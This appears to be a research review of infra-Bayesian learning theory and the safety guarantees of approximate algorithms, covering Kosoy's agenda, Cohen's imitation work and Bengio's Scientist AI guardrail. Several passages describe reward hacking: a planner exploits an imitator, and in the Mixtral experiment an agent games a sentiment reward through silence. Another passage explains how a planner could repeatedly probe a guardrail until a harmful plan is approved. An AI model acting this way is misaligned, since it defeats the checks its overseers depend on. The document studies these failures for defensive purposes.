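The Ambiguous Optimal Algorithm makes the fewest mistakes possible in the worst case. In every round, it works out how many mistakes an adversary could still force for each set of outcomes it could predict, and picks the set with the lowest number. With 20 possible outcomes there are about a million sets, and for each one the algorithm has to search through trees of possible future situations and outcomes, so it is useful mainly for theory.

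The Weighted Aggregation Algorithm is more practical. It discards every hypothesis that forbids something that has happened and gives each of the others a weight. Its prediction includes an outcome only if the hypotheses that permit that outcome have nearly all the weight. If the prediction includes an outcome that some hypothesis forbids, that hypothesis gains weight, which makes the algorithm less likely to include such outcomes again.

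In the class described earlier, each hypothesis fixes the answer to a different question and leaves all the others open. With 1,024 hypotheses, Kosoy's bound limits this algorithm to at most about 750 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. With a million hypotheses, the limit is about 1,070, less than 50% more.

The computing time grows with the number of hypotheses, because the algorithm updates every hypothesis's weight in every round. For an infinite class, Kosoy first replaces the hypotheses with a finite list of strategies. Each strategy copies a standard learner, except in a few chosen rounds where it substitutes a fixed answer. Even with two possible outcomes, 1,000 rounds and at most three substitutions, the list contains about 4.5 billion strategies. Kosoy doesn't analyze the running time.

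The bounds also assume that the true hypothesis is in the class and is never wrong. Partial descriptions are more likely to be true than complete ones, but few are true without exception. In one of Kosoy's examples, a messaging app learns which emojis to suggest. If a user once sends an emoji that makes no sense in the conversation, the algorithm permanently discards the true hypothesis. This is an awkward gap for a research programme meant to handle nonrealizable worlds. Kosoy left the problem open and reported that the usual methods for dealing with a wrong hypothesis class don't seem to work here.

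### The first working program

The program from May 2026 is a proof of concept for bandits and other problems without states. It represents the agent's belief by its extreme points, which are the corners of the set of possibilities. The lowest expected reward over a convex set always occurs at a corner if it has finitely many, so the agent can ignore everything in between. Each point consists of a probability distribution with a weight, plus a constant. In every round, the agent does the following:

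1. For each policy on a fixed list, calculate the expected reward at every extreme point and keep the lowest.
2. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest, and draw an action from it.
3. After the outcome, multiply the weight of each point by the probability it gave to that outcome. Add to its constant the reward the agent would have expected if something else had happened. Then rescale the whole set.

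The constant concerns events that didn't occur. Without it, the plan that looks best in the worst case before an observation might no longer look best afterwards, and the agent would then abandon it. The update is linear, so it creates no new corners, and the list never gets longer. The program also saves memory by storing only how often the agent has played each slot machine and how often that machine has paid out.

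The developers first gave the agent a belief with a single extreme point, in which case it should behave identically to a Bayesian agent. The two agents behaved identically on four pairs of slot machines.

In another experiment, the first machine pays with a probability between 30 and 70 per cent and the second with a probability between 40 and 80 per cent. An unknown process sets the probabilities anew each round, so the agent can't learn them. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 a round. If the probabilities are always 70 per cent for the first machine and 40 for the second, the agent loses 0.3 a round compared with playing the first. An agent that always plays the first machine can lose up to 0.5 a round. The developers report a lower worst-case regret than that of Bayesian agents, but the comparison isn't very informative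 because their Bayesian agents were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, such as 70 and 40 per cent. As the developers acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed combinations equally likely would also have chosen the second machine.

The developers measured the agent's regret in this experiment against an agent that knows the true probabilities, and that regret grows linearly with time. The benchmark in the theorems is the best worst-case value, which is 0.4 here, and the agent has no regret relative to it.

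The third experiment was Newcomb's problem. A predictor guesses whether the agent will take one box or two. A transparent box always contains $1, and an opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. For a predictor with accuracy q, taking one box earns 10q on average and taking both earns 11 − 10q, so one box is better if q is above 0.55. The agent made the best choice at every level of accuracy. An agent that follows causal decision theory would always take both boxes, reasoning that its choice can't change what is already in them. But the program gave its agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent again had nothing to learn. The theory in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also covers agents that meet such problems repeatedly and have to learn how to respond.

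The last experiment did involve learning. One machine gives a reward of 1 on 70 per cent of rounds and the other on 30 per cent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 on the 70 per cent machine. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't use one and plans for whichever kind of world is worse. Greedy agents always choose what looks best at the moment, while Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts on it. The wrong prior in the table gives a risky world a 1 per cent chance when the true figure is 99 per cent.

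| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, wrong prior | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, correct prior | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, wrong prior | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
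| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, correct prior | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which the dangerous machine has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each time it is played. Each play then yields 9.6 less on average than a play of the other machine. So the infra-Bayesian agent typically played the dangerous machine once, and the greedy agent with the wrong prior played it about 64 times, probably until it learned from the first catastrophe to stop.

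In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did almost as badly as it could. Each play of the worse machine adds 0.4 to its regret there, so a median regret of 39.6 means it chose the worse machine in 99 rounds out of 100. It avoids the better machine because that machine might be dangerous, so it never collects evidence that the machine is safe. Judging by the medians, this caution does better than assuming safety if more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky. The agent did not beat a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior in either kind of world. The experiment supports the modest claim that a credal set protects an agent against a very bad prior but considerably increases its regret when the danger is rare.

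The catastrophes in this experiment are also not traps in the strict sense, because the agent loses 1,000 and then carries on with the same two machines. A real trap would also take away later opportunities, which a problem without states can't represent.

### Why the number of extreme points matters

The program's work in each round grows with the number of extreme points. A range of probabilities for a single yes-or-no event has only two, but even a simple hypothesis can have many. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, and a hypothesis fixes only their average value, with 50 outcomes above the average and 50 below. One equation describes this credal set, but it has 2,500 extreme points, each a distribution that mixes one outcome from above the average with one from below. A set with a curved boundary, such as a disc, has infinitely many. A reply to a reader in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian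 Decision-Estimation Theory* confirms that the theory allows such sets.

Combining hypotheses can make the list much longer. Suppose an agent has ordinary Bayesian weights over 30 hypotheses, each with two extreme points. A single list for the mixture would need up to about a billion entries, one for every way of choosing one point from each hypothesis. A program can sometimes avoid this by storing the hypotheses separately, because the worst case of the weighted sum is the weighted sum of the hypotheses' worst cases.

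Extreme points also multiply over time. In the tiger example, the chance of extinction in a year without protection has two extreme values, 8 and 20 per cent. Over 40 such years, these values can form 2⁴⁰ sequences, about a trillion, and each is an extreme point of the credal set over complete histories. Backward planning needs only the two values for each year, so it makes 80 checks. A multi-step version of the program would therefore have to store its beliefs separately for each state. That is straightforward when the group knows the ranges, but much harder when the agent has to learn them or when the same unknown quantity affects many states.

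Planners don't necessarily need a list of a credal set's extreme points. The backward method in *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* works with any credal set whose worst case a subroutine can find efficiently. For the set with 2,500 extreme points, the subroutine would solve a small optimisation problem with one equation. But the 2026 program updates its belief point by point, so it would need a different update rule for sets described without such a list.

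Its developers list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation (such as neural networks) as open problems. Some work on problems with several steps is already under way. Keeping only some of the extreme points would be a simple way to save computing time, but the agent might then overlook its worst case.

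## Does a proved guarantee survive approximation?

Dropping extreme points can make the agent's worst case look better than it is, while adding extra ones would only make the agent too cautious. Other approximations differ in the same way, so whether a guarantee survives depends more on the direction of the error, and on whether the error shrinks as the agent learns, than on its size.

### Errors that do not shrink

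Suppose an exact algorithm has a regret of √T over T rounds, or 1,000 over a million rounds. A faster version picks slightly worse actions and loses another 0.01 in every round. Over a million rounds, this adds 10,000 to the regret, ten times the regret of the exact algorithm. The faster version may still be worth using, but its average regret never falls below 0.01 a round, so it lacks the property the theorem proves.

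A regret guarantee survives approximation if the error shrinks quickly enough. If the extra loss in round t is at most 1/(2√t), it adds up to at most about 1,000 over a million rounds, which only doubles a total regret of 1,000. By the last round, the algorithm has to be accurate to 0.0005. This is practical if halving the error doubles the computing time, because the time per round then grows only as √t. If computing time instead doubles whenever 1/error rises by one, the last round alone takes about 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps.

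Some theorems allow for a constant error from the start. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes agnostic regret bounds, which also cover environments outside the hypothesis class H. They have the form

regret ≤ f(T) + C · T · d(μ, H),

where f grows more slowly than T, C is a constant, and d(μ, H) is the distance from the true environment μ to the closest member of H. Zanette and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for reinforcement learning, using estimates of value instead of models of the environment. Few such results exist outside prediction, and as far as Kosoy can tell, a Bayes-optimal policy doesn't automatically satisfy them.

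Whether the bound is useful depends largely on how d measures distance. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of producing an event that the closest hypothesis rules out, at least one such event will almost certainly occur over 1,000 rounds. If d compares the probabilities of whole histories, the distance is then close to its maximum and the bound is useless.

Even the smallest possible constant error may be too expensive to reach. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) considers a learner that imitates a demonstrator whose policy isn't in the learner's class Π. With n demonstrations and probability 1 − δ, one method keeps the squared distance between their behaviour below roughly

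log(|Π| / δ) / n + the squared distance to the closest policy in Π.

Ignoring constants, for a million policies and δ = 1 per cent, the first term is about 0.002 after 10,000 demonstrations and 0.00002 after a million. More demonstrations do not reduce the second term. According to the paper, this method is unlikely to have an efficient implementation in general.

A bound on total loss also doesn't show how the loss is spread. A loss of 10,000 over a million rounds could come from a small loss in every round or from a single catastrophe. If an approximation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal error in each round, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 50,000. In a world with traps, the chance of a fatal error per round therefore has to fall fast enough that its sum over the agent's whole life stays small.

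### Hypotheses that drop out

A guarantee can also fail because an approximation discards an unlikely hypothesis. Suppose an agent asks for help whenever any hypothesis with more than 1 per cent of the weight predicts disaster. If a hypothesis with 5 per cent of the weight predicts disaster, the agent asks. An agent that saves computation by keeping only its best hypothesis, which has the other 95 per cent, goes ahead without asking. This is a small example of Christiano's worry about efficient algorithms. The two agents' probabilities never differ by more than 5 percentage points, so a test of average accuracy might hardly distinguish them.

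*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for which models an agent has to keep, taken from the imitation proposal that Christiano discussed. The agent ranks its models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w and α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never drops it.

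If the true model starts with a weight of one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, α has to be below one in 100 million. The agent never keeps more than 1/α models, but here that limit is above 100 million. In practice the list may be far shorter, since evidence usually concentrates the weight on a few models, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

Kosoy suggested an ensemble of separately trained networks, which would take less computation. An optimistic assumption is that each training run picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its weight. An ensemble of 10 would then miss a hypothesis with 5 per cent of the weight about 60 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 1 per cent would take 90 networks, and even 90 won't be enough if the networks are too alike. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where catastrophes are possible, unless someone has a strong argument that the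 ensemble covers every important possibility.

### Errors on the safe side

Suppose a credal set allows a machine's success rate to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 in any round, so its guaranteed rate is 0.3. An agent that saves memory by keeping only the values 0.5 and 0.6 will calculate a guaranteed rate of 0.5 instead of 0.3. It would then wrongly prefer this machine to one whose success rate is always 0.4. If the rate turns out to be 0.3, the evidence contradicts the shortened hypothesis, and the agent may discard it even though the original hypothesis was true.

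Widening the range to 0.2–0.8 gives a floor of 0.2, which is lower than necessary but valid. In general, if a credal set C is contained in a larger set C′, then

min over P in C′ of E(r | P) ≤ min over P in C of E(r | P).

A one-sided approximation, which replaces the set C with a set C′ that contains it, preserves the bound. If nature's choices stay within C, they also stay within C′, so the widened class still contains a true hypothesis, as the theorem requires. Shrinking the set can make the hypothesis false, and then the theorem no longer applies.

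However, the theorem now guarantees the agent only T · V′ minus its regret, instead of T · V minus its regret, where V is the original worst-case value and V′ is the worst-case value after widening. In the example, the difference is 0.1 a round, or 100,000 over a million rounds. A fixed amount of extra caution is also a constant error, but it weakens the guarantee without making it false. It can still lead to worse choices. With a floor of 0.2, the agent would prefer a machine with a fixed 25 per cent chance of success.

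Widening a credal set can make worst-case planning feasible. Such planning is NP-hard in general when the set links different states, but the agent can replace the set with the smallest separate sets, one for each state, that together enclose it. The planner who allows eight hours for a six-hour boat trip is doing this, and wastes two hours as a result.

Small amounts of caution can add up over many steps. If a tiger population has at least a 94 per cent chance of surviving each year, it has at least an 8.4 per cent chance of surviving forty years. Lowering the yearly figure to 93 per cent reduces the forty-year minimum to 5.5 per cent, about a third less. A practical method would therefore need to limit how much it widens the sets, since a range from 0 to 1 is always valid but gives the agent no information.

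The widened hypotheses must also still satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Kosoy's algorithm IUCB requires credal sets defined by equations. Leaving out the same equation from every hypothesis widens the sets and keeps them in this form, but if an equation is replaced with a range of values, the sets no longer have the required form.

In IUCB, underestimating the reward is safe when the agent evaluates a credal set, but not when it decides which hypotheses to test. The algorithm looks for the candidate hypothesis with the highest worst-case value. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees 0.7 a round, but a quick search finds only a candidate that guarantees 0.6. If the agent then earns 0.6 a round, nothing it observes contradicts its choice, and it may go on losing 0.1 a round indefinitely.

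### Worlds outside the reduced class

Shrinking a hypothesis class to save computing time leaves more worlds outside it, and Matolcsi's counterexamples show how badly a learner can fail in those worlds. One agent plays a bad action for as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, yet has almost no regret on any bandit. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* adds that the agent could tolerate up to √n repetitions in n rounds, provided the numbers of 0s and 1s also stay within √n of each other. Over 10,000 rounds that allows 100 repetitions, while fair coin flips produce about 5,000. The agent would therefore still have low regret on bandits, but it would keep playing the bad action in an alternating world with a little noise.

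Worst-case planning doesn't automatically remove this flaw. Suppose the agent loses 1 for taking the bad action and another 10 whenever it observes a 1, and its hypotheses are all robust bandits. An adversary that could produce 1s at will would produce one every round, and the agent would lose 10 a round. With the alternating sequence, the agent loses only 6 a round on average, including 1 for the bad action. Under each of its hypotheses, the agent therefore loses almost nothing by being unprepared for that sequence.

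A rough partial description can be enough to rule out the flaw. Matolcsi considers a world that shows a 1 in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 in all other rounds. Imagine an agent that plays the bad action whenever it has seen exactly this sequence so far. Under one of its hypotheses, every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the other bits can be anything. An adversary bound by this rule could show 1s in about 66.7 per cent of rounds. The square-free sequence has 1s in only 60.8 per cent, which lowers the agent's loss by about 0.59 a round, but the bad action then raises it by 1. The flaw would therefore cause a regret of about 0.41 a round under this hypothesis, so a policy with low regret can't have it.

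This example is good evidence for the infra-Bayesian approach, because the hypothesis is feasible to use and far simpler than the true sequence. Like widening a credal set, it works because the description leaves much unspecified but contains nothing false.

The guarantee still covers only the total. Matolcsi's *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* (2023) describes an agent that has to guess each bit of a sequence in which every fourth bit is 0. Such an agent will get at least about a quarter of its guesses right, but it might guess all the fourth bits wrong and get others right instead. Kosoy sees no fault in this, since a wrong guess might somehow make other bits easier to guess, and what matters is overall success.

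Matolcsi finds this more worrying when the agent has to learn that a hot stove burns. If enough good things happen that no hypothesis explains, the agent's total reward rises above the guaranteed level, and the bound no longer rules out touching the stove. Kosoy replied that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. Kosoy also suggested a stricter standard, that the agent converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis, but withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true without sharing an optimal policy, so no agent could always meet the standard.

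### False promises and simplicity priors

Computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the agent again loses 1 for each round it plays the bad action and 10 for each 1 it observes. Its actions don't affect what it observes, but it doesn't know this. Its observations spell out, in Morse code, an offer of 1,000 rounds of 0s if it first plays the bad action until round 1,000. The agent complies, but the promised run of 0s never comes, and its observations then spell out an apology and the same offer for round 10,000.

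With a suitable prior, the agent believes the message each time, because hypotheses in which the promise is true predicted the Morse code and nearly all others made it extremely unlikely. The agent stops complying only when the promised reward is too far away to justify continuing. Matolcsi calculates that this takes about (ln 5)/9, or 18 per cent, of its effective lifetime. None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, and the class is learnable. The agent fails because the class does not include a world where the promises are repeatedly false.

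The prior in this example is contrived. A simplicity prior might do better, since a world where the message is true is hardly simpler than one where the opposite is true. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction learns to predict the even-numbered bits of a sequence if they are all 0, whether or not the odd-numbered bits are computable. Nobody had proved the corresponding result for even-numbered bits that are 0 only 80 per cent of the time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also lists as an open problem whether such results hold for versions of Solomonoff induction with limited memory or time, which are the only versions that could run.

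In 2011 Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that used context tree weighting instead of a mixture over all programs, and random simulations of the future instead of exact planning. It learned small games, including a three-card version of poker and a simplified Pac-Man. More simulations reduce the planning error, but no amount of computing time restores the hypotheses that context trees leave out, such as those in which the next observation depends on something that happened long ago. The games tested the agent's ability, not whether a guarantee survives approximation, and AIXI has no regret bound over all computable worlds that an approximation could preserve.

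### A planner that exploits an imitator

The most direct experimental evidence comes from Cohen and colleagues, who examined what happens when a planner relies on an approximate imitator. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a language model while penalising it for moving too far from a base model, which has learned to imitate human text. They measure how far it has moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

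KL(π ‖ β) = the expected value, under π, of log(π / β),

where π and β are the probabilities that the new policy and the base policy give to a series of actions. With a budget of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the agent can make certain something that the base model would do once in about 22,000 attempts. No finite budget lets it do something that the base model would never do.

But the base model only approximates the people it imitates, and training barely penalizes it for occasionally doing things they never do. Suppose these people never press a certain button, while the base model presses it once in a thousand times. Training aims to make KL(people ‖ base model) small, and here it is only about 0.001. An agent that also presses the button once in a thousand times matches the base model exactly, so KL(agent ‖ base model) is zero. Yet KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite, because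 the people never press the button.

Making the imitator more Bayesian doesn't help, as Cohen and colleagues prove for Solomonoff induction. Any model of the people has an altered version with an added instruction to pursue high reward once some event E has occurred for the first time. The two models make the same predictions before E, so data from before E can't lower the altered model's weight relative to the original's. If the added instruction takes 20 bits, the altered model keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward with a KL divergence from the imitator of only about 20 bits, or 14 nats. This is true however much data the imitator is trained on, and even if the people would never behave that way.

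More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. The improvement is extremely slow, because the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. The agent played a teacher, and the unmodified base model played the student. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, which another model scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the KL budget for the whole conversation was 10 or 20 nats. The researchers ran three experiments at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

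With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model gave further silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the budget. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's 88.7 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7 per cent. In longer conversations, the share of empty responses stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

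The experiment confirms that a planner can push an imitator into simple behaviour that the humans it imitates would rarely or never show. The theoretical argument also relies on the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. The experiment doesn't confirm that claim, because silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian imitator.

The proposed remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator from the original imitation proposal, which is a one-sided approximation. Its probability for an action x, ν(x), is the lowest that any retained model gives. If the true model μ is among these, then ν(x) ≤ μ(x), and therefore

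KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ).

So any policy that stays within the budget relative to the approximation also does so relative to the people. Ideally, the agent still asks for help when its models disagree. In the original proposal, the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare.

This guarantee provably survives an error in the imitator. But the pessimistic imitator is itself intractable, and Cohen and colleagues ran no experiments with it because nobody knew how to approximate it efficiently. Any such approximation would also have to err on the safe side.

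### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues hope to make a safe system by training a network to approximate the Bayesian mixture of all theories. Their "Scientist AI", proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a formal safety argument.

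Their system learns from a fixed dataset that distinguishes facts from claims, so a written claim that the Earth is flat doesn't count as the same kind of evidence as a measurement. Training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers. When the system is in use, a guardrail uses the network to estimate possible harm and withholds an answer if the predicted increase in risk exceeds a threshold. The paper sets out requirements for preparing the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

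The simplest result applies as computing time grows without limit. If the network converges to the exact Bayesian answer, and a guardrail based on that answer would be safe enough, the real guardrail becomes safe enough too. For a network that hasn't converged, Bengio and colleagues suggest a safety margin. If the guardrail should block anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm, and the network's error is at most 0.4 percentage points, blocking everything above 0.6 per cent is enough. This is again a one-sided approximation, and it requires a reliable upper bound on the error. The paper leaves measuring that error to future work. It proves that confident mistakes become rare, but only by assuming that the network converges on the kinds of query it will receive.

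A low error rate is less reassuring when a planner searches for the errors. If the guardrail approves one harmful plan in 1,000, a planner that submits 1,000 harmful plans has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved, assuming independent errors. Cohen, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, had already shown with Mixtral that reinforcement learning can find this sort of weakness in an imitator. The safety argument does not cover adversarial queries or agents built on top of the predictor.

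The main theorem concerns networks at any stage of training. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by

C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. For example, if R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training should favour such underestimates.

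These arguments are plausible, but no one has measured either quantity. The paper acknowledges that R could be much larger if dangerous errors hardly affect the training loss.

The theorem also does not cover two of the dangers that matter most to Kosoy. The first is harm from honest mistakes due to limited data or computing time, and one such mistake is enough to lead an agent into a trap. The second is that the exact Bayesian answer, which the theorem uses to measure safety, may itself give great weight to Christiano's simulation hypothesis. The theorem rules this out only by assuming that a guardrail based on the exact answer would be safe enough.

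### What would settle each case

| Approximation | Danger that returns | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with a fixed error | Regret grows in proportion to time; with traps, disaster becomes likely | A proof that the error shrinks fast enough at polynomial cost |
| One hypothesis or a small ensemble | The agent doesn't notice a plausible warning or a malign hypothesis | Tests with planted hypotheses; a proof that the search never misses the true one |
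| A credal set that is too small | A false worst case | An efficient method that always encloses the true set, with a limit on the added width |
| A hypothesis class that is too small | Failure in simple worlds outside it | A feasible class of partial hypotheses that provably leaves little unexplained |
| An ordinary imitator as the standard for a planner | The planner amplifies actions that people would never take | The Mixtral experiment with a feasible pessimistic imitator |
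| A network trained towards the Bayesian answer | Confident errors on rare questions; possibly coordinated ones | A proved limit on the error; tests of whether training favours dangerous predictors |

A test with planted hypotheses could be small. Researchers could generate training sequences from two rules that agree until a signal appears, after which one rule leads to disaster. If 5 per cent of the sequences follow the dangerous rule, the exact Bayesian probability of disaster at the first signal is 5 per cent, and an agent with a 1 per cent threshold should ask for help. The researchers could then make the dangerous rule rarer or more complicated and see when an ensemble fails to detect it. A failure would show that the ensemble is an unsafe substitute for the exact calculation, but success would be weaker evidence, because the ensemble could still miss hypotheses nobody thought to plant.

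Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their argument by comparing networks with about the same training loss and checking whether anything that influences training, such as gradient size, predicts which ones underestimate harm. A strong correlation would mean that training might favour dangerous predictors by accident. The test would need a harmless stand-in for danger, such as a coordinated error about a fictional risk, and the result would apply to real dangers only as far as the stand-in resembles them.

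## Could such an algorithm compete with trained networks and be ready in time?

Even an algorithm whose guarantee survives approximation would protect people only if developers chose it over cheaper alternatives and it was ready before AI systems became powerful enough to need it.

### Alignment overhead

Kosoy claims in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that physicalist superimitation, in which an AI infers its user's goals and pursues them, would not limit the AI's capability much. The AI would optimise directly for goals in the world, with no restrictions on its knowledge, its methods or the size of its impact. It could use plans that no human understands, whereas an AI restricted to plans its user understands could not, however much computing power it had. The overhead of superimitation would therefore be mostly extra data and computation. But the AI has to be able to think better than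 its user. Kosoy warns that a system whose only advantage was better sensors and controls might be "very uncompetitive".

A footnote to Kosoy's claim names three possible sources of overhead and gives no estimate for any of them.

One difficulty is the unusual loss function. When engineers train a network, they can usually calculate its score on each example with little computation. Calculating the superimitation objective requires searching for agents, testing which of them is the user, and inferring what that user wants, and the answers can differ from one hypothesis to the next. Developers might need to do some of this computation only once, because the protocol uses the goals the user had before the AI began to influence them. But the current agency measure is uncomputable, so nobody can say how much computation the objective would require.

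The objective may also require more data, because the AI never observes how well it is doing by the user's standards. Kosoy points out that agents with hidden rewards may be unable to learn even in worlds without traps. For simple problems without states, the theory of partial monitoring shows how much hidden rewards can increase an agent's losses. Suppose an assistant can do each job in one of two ways and finds out how well it went only by interrupting the user, which is as bad as doing a job badly. After 10,000 questions, it can compare the two methods to within about 0.01. Over a million jobs, the questions are as bad as 10,000 badly done jobs, and the remaining error can add up to about 10,000 more. An ordinary bandit algorithm, which observes every reward, loses the equivalent of only about 1,000. If the assistant can't ask and nothing else it observes reveals which method is better,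 it never learns. A superimitator would have to get this information by watching the user, and no regret bound covers that case yet.

Prior shaping, which means adjusting the AI's starting beliefs to deal with traps, also adds overhead. The amount depends on how the algorithm uses those beliefs. Suppose the adjustment makes the true hypothesis 1,000 times less likely at the start. A Bayesian predictor would incur at most about 7 units of extra log-loss over its whole life, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7. In the imitation scheme by Cohen and colleagues, where the AI asks for help when plausible models disagree, the limit on the number of questions would be 1,000 times higher. The designers therefore have to make dangerous hypotheses less likely without making the true one much less likely. Kosoy's randomly wired automaton attempts this, but it is only a sketch.

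Caution also reduces performance. In the slot-machine experiments of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the cautious agent hardly ever used the better machine, even in mostly safe worlds. However, only the caution that an unaligned competitor would skip, such as caution about harming other people, counts as alignment overhead. The competitor still has to deal with many of the same traps, because every developer wants a robot that doesn't walk off a cliff.

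The last source of overhead on Kosoy's list is prior shaping against harmful side effects of computation. If the AI varies the exact code it runs, as Kosoy suggests, the overhead depends on how selective it can be among versions. Suppose one in a trillion versions of a program would exploit a hardware flaw. An AI that picks a version at random has a one-in-a-trillion chance of running one that does. If it always picks the fastest of 100 random versions, the risk is at most 100 times higher. The overhead is then the speed the AI gives up by being less selective, which could be small.

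The three sources on Kosoy's list are all additions to a learning algorithm that is assumed to be as good as a trained network already. The list omits the work of developing that algorithm, which may be the largest item. If trained networks are learners for a frugal universal prior, the assumption is harmless. Otherwise, researchers have to invent a learner that matches trained networks, and the only infra-Bayesian program so far is limited to choosing between slot machines.

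Kosoy also acknowledged that someone might prove that a large overhead is unavoidable. Nayebi's lower bounds concern communication and matter mainly when there are many agents or objectives, so Kosoy's question remains open. A government or leading company might still pay for a protocol that cost ten times as much as its competitors, but probably not for one whose cost grew in proportion to the number of plausible hypotheses.

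### Two researchers and a short deadline

The core of the effort is small. In an undated funding application for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, Kosoy lists a team of two, Kosoy and Alexander Appel, and reports spending about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Kosoy sought about a year's funding for a third researcher, but the application raised nothing on the site where it was posted.

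Other contributors include Ogren, Pathak and several junior researchers whom Kosoy has mentored. AISI lists learning theory among its Alignment Project's research areas, but its agenda is mainly about how training affects the way models generalise.

More researchers would probably help. The alignment researcher Nate Soares has argued that adding people to an alignment research programme doesn't speed it up much. Kosoy disagrees in the case of this agenda, because many of its problems are ready to work on and don't depend on one another. In a later review, Kosoy wrote that there were still more such problems than researchers, and that a shortage of competent researchers was still the main limit on progress.

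In 2023 Kosoy thought that progress had been good for the hours invested but that most of the work lay ahead, and it still does. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* has 18 numbered research directions, many with several parts. One part of the third direction was to analyse the computational complexity of infra-Bayesian bandits. Kosoy and Pathak did not find an efficient learner until 2026, and it covers only a special case. The search for a frugal prior and the theory of metacognitive agents are much larger tasks, and most of the work on superimitation would come after them.

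Forecasts of AI progress leave little time for this. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, then about thirteen months away, at 65 per cent (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Legg uses the term to mean roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This is one person's estimate, and such an AI need not be able to overpower humanity, so the real deadline could be later. Kosoy's 2023 essay ends with "See you all in 2028" and the footnote "I hope...". At the pace of the last three years, the agenda will not produce a working system by 2028, or for many years afterwards.

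### AI systems that prove theorems

People set that pace, but in 2026 AI systems began to do mathematical research. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

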